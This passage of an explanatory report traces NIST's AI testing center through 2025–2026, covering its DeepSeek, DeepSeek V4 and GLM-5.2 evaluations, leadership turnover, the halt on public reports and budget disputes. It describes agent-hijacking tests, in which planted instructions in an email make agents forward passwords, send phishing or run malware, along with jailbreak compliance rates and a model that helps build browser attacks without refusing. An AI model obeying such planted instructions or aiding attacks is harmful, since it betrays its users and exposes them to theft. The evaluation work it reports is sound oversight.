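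Congress's 2020 law limits how far NIST can go. It still requires the agency to define fairness and bias, and the White House cannot repeal it through an action plan. NIST's description of the order also mentions only the AI RMF itself, not the Generative AI Profile, which contains more on two of the disputed subjects, disinformation and environmental harm.

In August 2026, 13 months after the order, NIST still described the revised version as "in progress". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency last edited on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework under its original name. NIST meanwhile continued to build on the old text, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, apply the framework to AI.

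### The evaluation of DeepSeek's models

CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) called it the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and federal agencies. The main results below come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

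| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost of similar performance, 13 benchmarks | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions |
| A common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
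| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading ones as US models |

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In a hijacking test, the agent encounters instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's email, and one message might contain an instruction to forward the user's password. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

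NIST's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. An agent 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions would do so 12% of the time if the American rate were 1%, but 60% of the time if it were 5%. The jailbreak result is more informative because NIST gives both rates, 94% and 8%.

The result on party narratives also depends on the language of the questions. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, NIST reported that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

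Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Divyansh Kaushik, who had defended Christiano's qualifications in 2024 and now worked at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that the findings confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. AISI had been more cautious in interpreting its tests of o1.

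Eric Hartford, who develops AI models without the usual restrictions on their answers, called the evaluation a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford argued that outsiders could not reproduce results from private benchmarks and that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. Hartford also objected that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, which anyone can download and run. CAISI did include the open model gpt-oss, but it left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. MeriTalk noted that xAI's Grok was also missing. All four American models in the evaluation came from the two companies that had signed agreements with AISI in 2024.

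Hartford mainly objected that CAISI had confused two ways of using DeepSeek. The company's app sends users' data to servers in China, but people who download a model can keep their data on their own machines. Even Just Security, which draws on CAISI's findings to argue that Chinese models are a threat, accepts that users can inspect downloaded models and run them entirely on American hardware.

But CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models rather than DeepSeek's own service, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). The hijacking and jailbreak results therefore apply to people who run the models themselves. Keeping data away from DeepSeek would not stop an agent from following instructions in a malicious email. Hartford's stronger point is that CAISI presented no evidence of a backdoor, one of the threats Lutnick had told it to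 look for.

Developers cannot easily train a model on private benchmark questions they have never seen, an advantage Hartford did not consider, but readers must trust CAISI to have run the tests properly. CAISI partly addressed this problem in a later evaluation of DeepSeek V4. NIST reported that CAISI had first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, to rule out errors in its setup. CAISI also compared results on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report with results on others. These checks make the later evaluation easier to trust, but they cannot confirm the private results from 2025.

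### Money for AI adoption

Carson warned in June 2025 that CAISI would need enough resources and authority to do its job. The administration wanted to cut NIST's overall budget, according to Axios, but MacKenzie noted that it proposed to maintain funding for AI research in fiscal year 2026.

Burkhardt's largest AI announcement that year came on 22 December 2025, when NIST said it would spend $20 million on two centers with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. That was twice the maximum NIST could receive to set up AISI in 2024. One center would work on manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Both would develop AI agents, encourage companies to adopt them, evaluate the technology, and reduce the risks of relying on insecure AI. NIST planned to pay for the centers from existing resources.

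Burkhardt said the goal was "to remove barriers to American AI innovation" and speed up the use of American AI around the world. Burkhardt put more weight on getting products into use than Copan, who had stressed public trust in 2019. NIST also planned to put up to $70 million over five years into an institute for AI in manufacturing, with at least as much coming from outside the federal government.

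## Three heads in one year and control from the White House, 2026

Burkhardt was still acting director of NIST when Arvind Raman, Trump's choice for the permanent job, testified to the Senate in March 2026. Raman's field was measurement at very small scales. According to NIST, his research at Purdue covered atomic force microscopy (which maps a surface by moving a tiny probe across it), biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He had often worked with the agency's nanotechnology researchers.

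### Raman before the Senate

Raman told the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 March that he wanted an era of "maximum American innovation" (*Statement of Arvind Raman*, 2026). He said NIST would work with industry, promote trusted technology standards abroad so that American products could reach wider markets, and help American companies adopt new technology faster. He praised NIST's work on measuring AI and promised to help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. He did not mention CAISI, model testing or the risks of AI. Like Burkhardt, he emphasized getting American products into use.

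The AI RMF came up only when senators questioned Raman. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said the Biden administration had diverted NIST from its "objective, science-based mission" when it put out the framework, according to Zhang (2026) in *Senators Grill NIST Director Nominee*. Cruz asked Raman to commit to an apolitical NIST that would not serve "divisive left-wing ideology", even under the guise of safety, and Raman did. Cruz did not mention that Congress had ordered the framework in a law that took effect during Trump's first term. The pledge mattered in practice because Raman would inherit the unfinished revision of the AI RMF.

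Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted Raman to defend standards inside the administration. She complained that people hear the word "standards" and think of regulation, though the process is voluntary. Raman agreed that leading in standards was extremely important and said American values should underpin international commerce.

Much of the hearing concerned money that NIST administers under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The Commerce Department had moved to take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran a national semiconductor research center under the act. Congress had also provided $175 million in fiscal year 2026 for a program that helps small manufacturers, and senators of both parties objected that NIST was reportedly withholding funds from it. Raman said he did not know the specifics but promised to restore the manufacturing money once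 an inspector general's investigation was resolved. Cantwell told him to read up and come back with an answer.

The committee approved Raman on 12 March by 16 votes to 12, with every Republican in favor and most Democrats against (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). On 18 May the full Senate voted 46–43 to confirm a group of nominees that included him, so that tally is weak evidence of senators' views of him. Lutnick swore him in on 30 June.

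### Burns, Fall and the vacancy

By then CAISI had lost one director and was about to lose another. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. He left the post within days, and two explanations circulated.

According to the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in a legal fight with the company, which had told the Pentagon that it could not use Anthropic's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) instead reports that the Commerce Department selected someone else while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different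 direction.

The accounts differ on whether Burns had really started, but they are otherwise compatible, because the department could have changed its choice under White House pressure. The department gave no motive for so quick a reversal. The Post's account includes one, which makes it more persuasive, though it too reached the public through unofficial channels.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE. In his first weeks, the center expanded its testing agreements with industry. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted him in early May as saying that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding the most advanced models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that xAI, Google and Microsoft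 were parties to testing agreements, and that the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements the same month without explanation. The companies' participation remained voluntary, as it had been for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Mitchell, who first reported the resignation on 20 July, gave no reason for it. A department spokesperson said Raman would serve as acting director of CAISI, which put him in direct charge of NIST's most contested unit three weeks after he took over NIST itself. He still held both jobs in early November, and the department had apparently named no permanent head by early December.

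### What a public evaluation contained

On 1 May, shortly after Fall's appointment, CAISI published a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives scores on nine benchmarks in five fields. Outsiders stood to lose this kind of information if such reports stopped. The table groups the three mathematics tests and compares DeepSeek's model with two American ones.

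| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, estimated from a subset | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Olympiad and research science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
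| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Three school mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

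p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek's model means that its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

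CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's best model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's model scored close to Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, and the large gaps were in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles. CAISI and the puzzles' developer keep the program-rewriting and puzzle questions private, so part of Hartford's objection to the 2025 report still applied. But CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and the public hacking challenges also showed a wide gap.

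The report was useful to buyers as well as security officials. CAISI found that DeepSeek's model cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The difference across all seven ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### The June order and the halt on publication

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave a large part of cyber testing to other agencies. According to a letter to the White House from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, Trump directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models (Budd, 2026). The same agencies would set the threshold at which a model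 counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

The obvious reason for secrecy is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. In 2024, NSA and CISA experts had helped AISI with its cyber tests of o1, and the two institutes had published the results. Now the security agencies would run their own process, and the public might never see its findings.

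A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeated the Journal's report and described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see.

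Budd wrote on 26 June to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He supported giving the NSA a role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August other members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By then OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

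That summer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over their hacking abilities, then lifted them after about two weeks. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the initial ban on foreign users chaotic and cited the administration's contradictory impulses on regulation as a reason to doubt its oversight of AI. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may be true, but it was a company's description of a government finding about its own product, and a published report would have let outsiders check it.

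### What NIST still published

The halt was not complete. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July, and NIST published the assessment on 17 July, more than five weeks after the reported instruction.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused during ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on a browser component. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it and all of them failed, a much better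 result than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI cautioned that people who run a downloadable model themselves can remove its safeguards altogether.

The assessment also contained new results for American models. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on the test of building browser attacks, against 21% for GLM-5.2. So the center still published figures on a leading American model's hacking ability after the reported halt, though only as a comparison in a report about a Chinese model.

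NIST also continued to issue guidance on testing models. In the spring it had taken comments on a CAISI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. On 7 August it released a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), intended for the many fields that use AI. Another part of the agency, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a program in July that grades models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October CAISI joined the NSA, CISA and others in issuing advice on preparing for AI incidents (NSA, 2026).

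On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift matters because the danger often lies in what a person can do with a model, and a benchmark tests only the model. In a typical study, one group gets a model and another gets only ordinary tools such as a search engine. If 30% of the first group complete a difficult laboratory protocol and 20% of the second do, the uplift is ten percentage points. NIST had drawn on such research for the Generative AI Profile's entry on biological weapons.

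The center seems to have stopped publishing reports about particular models, but it continued to publish guidance. The Associated Press overstated the halt in November when it wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center's page under its new name still had only one news item, the GLM-5.2 assessment from July.

### A third name and new reporting lines

By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI of every kind. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. By 12 October the term was also in CAISI's name, which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

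The center's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same work on voluntary agreements, demonstrable risks and foreign systems that Lutnick had assigned in June 2025, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The center is still to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, so it keeps a role alongside the classified process in the June order.

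Control over the staff was changing more than the mission was. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed and well before the June order. It would also explain why Budd addressed his letter to them and only copied Lutnick. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

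Neither story described a formal transfer, so Raman officially remained in charge of the center. If the reports are right, however, its senior staff took direction from people outside his agency.

Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Supporters of the move say a center closer to the president would be more prominent and perhaps better funded. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

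No altered test result has come to light. But the critics can point to the halt on publication and, if the Post's account is correct, to the removal of a qualified director over a past employer. Both happened while the center was firmly inside the Commerce Department, which suggests that being there gave it little protection. The supporters' case is so far a prediction. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes. Being closer to the White House could change that if officials there used the center's tests in their decisions. In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but two months later his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

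### Ten million dollars and no statute

The promised money had not arrived by November either. ABC News reported that the center received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The $10 million was no more than Congress had allowed for setting up AISI in 2024, although the center now had more companies to work with and foreign models to assess. NIST as a whole did better than the administration had proposed, with a budget increase of about 2% for fiscal year 2026.

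Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. The American Institute of Physics news service FYI, for which Zhang writes, reported that spending decisions would wait for the lame-duck session of Congress, between the November elections and the arrival of new members in January. The center's next budget therefore appeared unsettled when the questions about its independence became public.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the center a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. Such a law would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or move it out of NIST. To protect the center's findings, Congress would also have to specify who appoints the director, who may instruct the staff and which results the center must publish.
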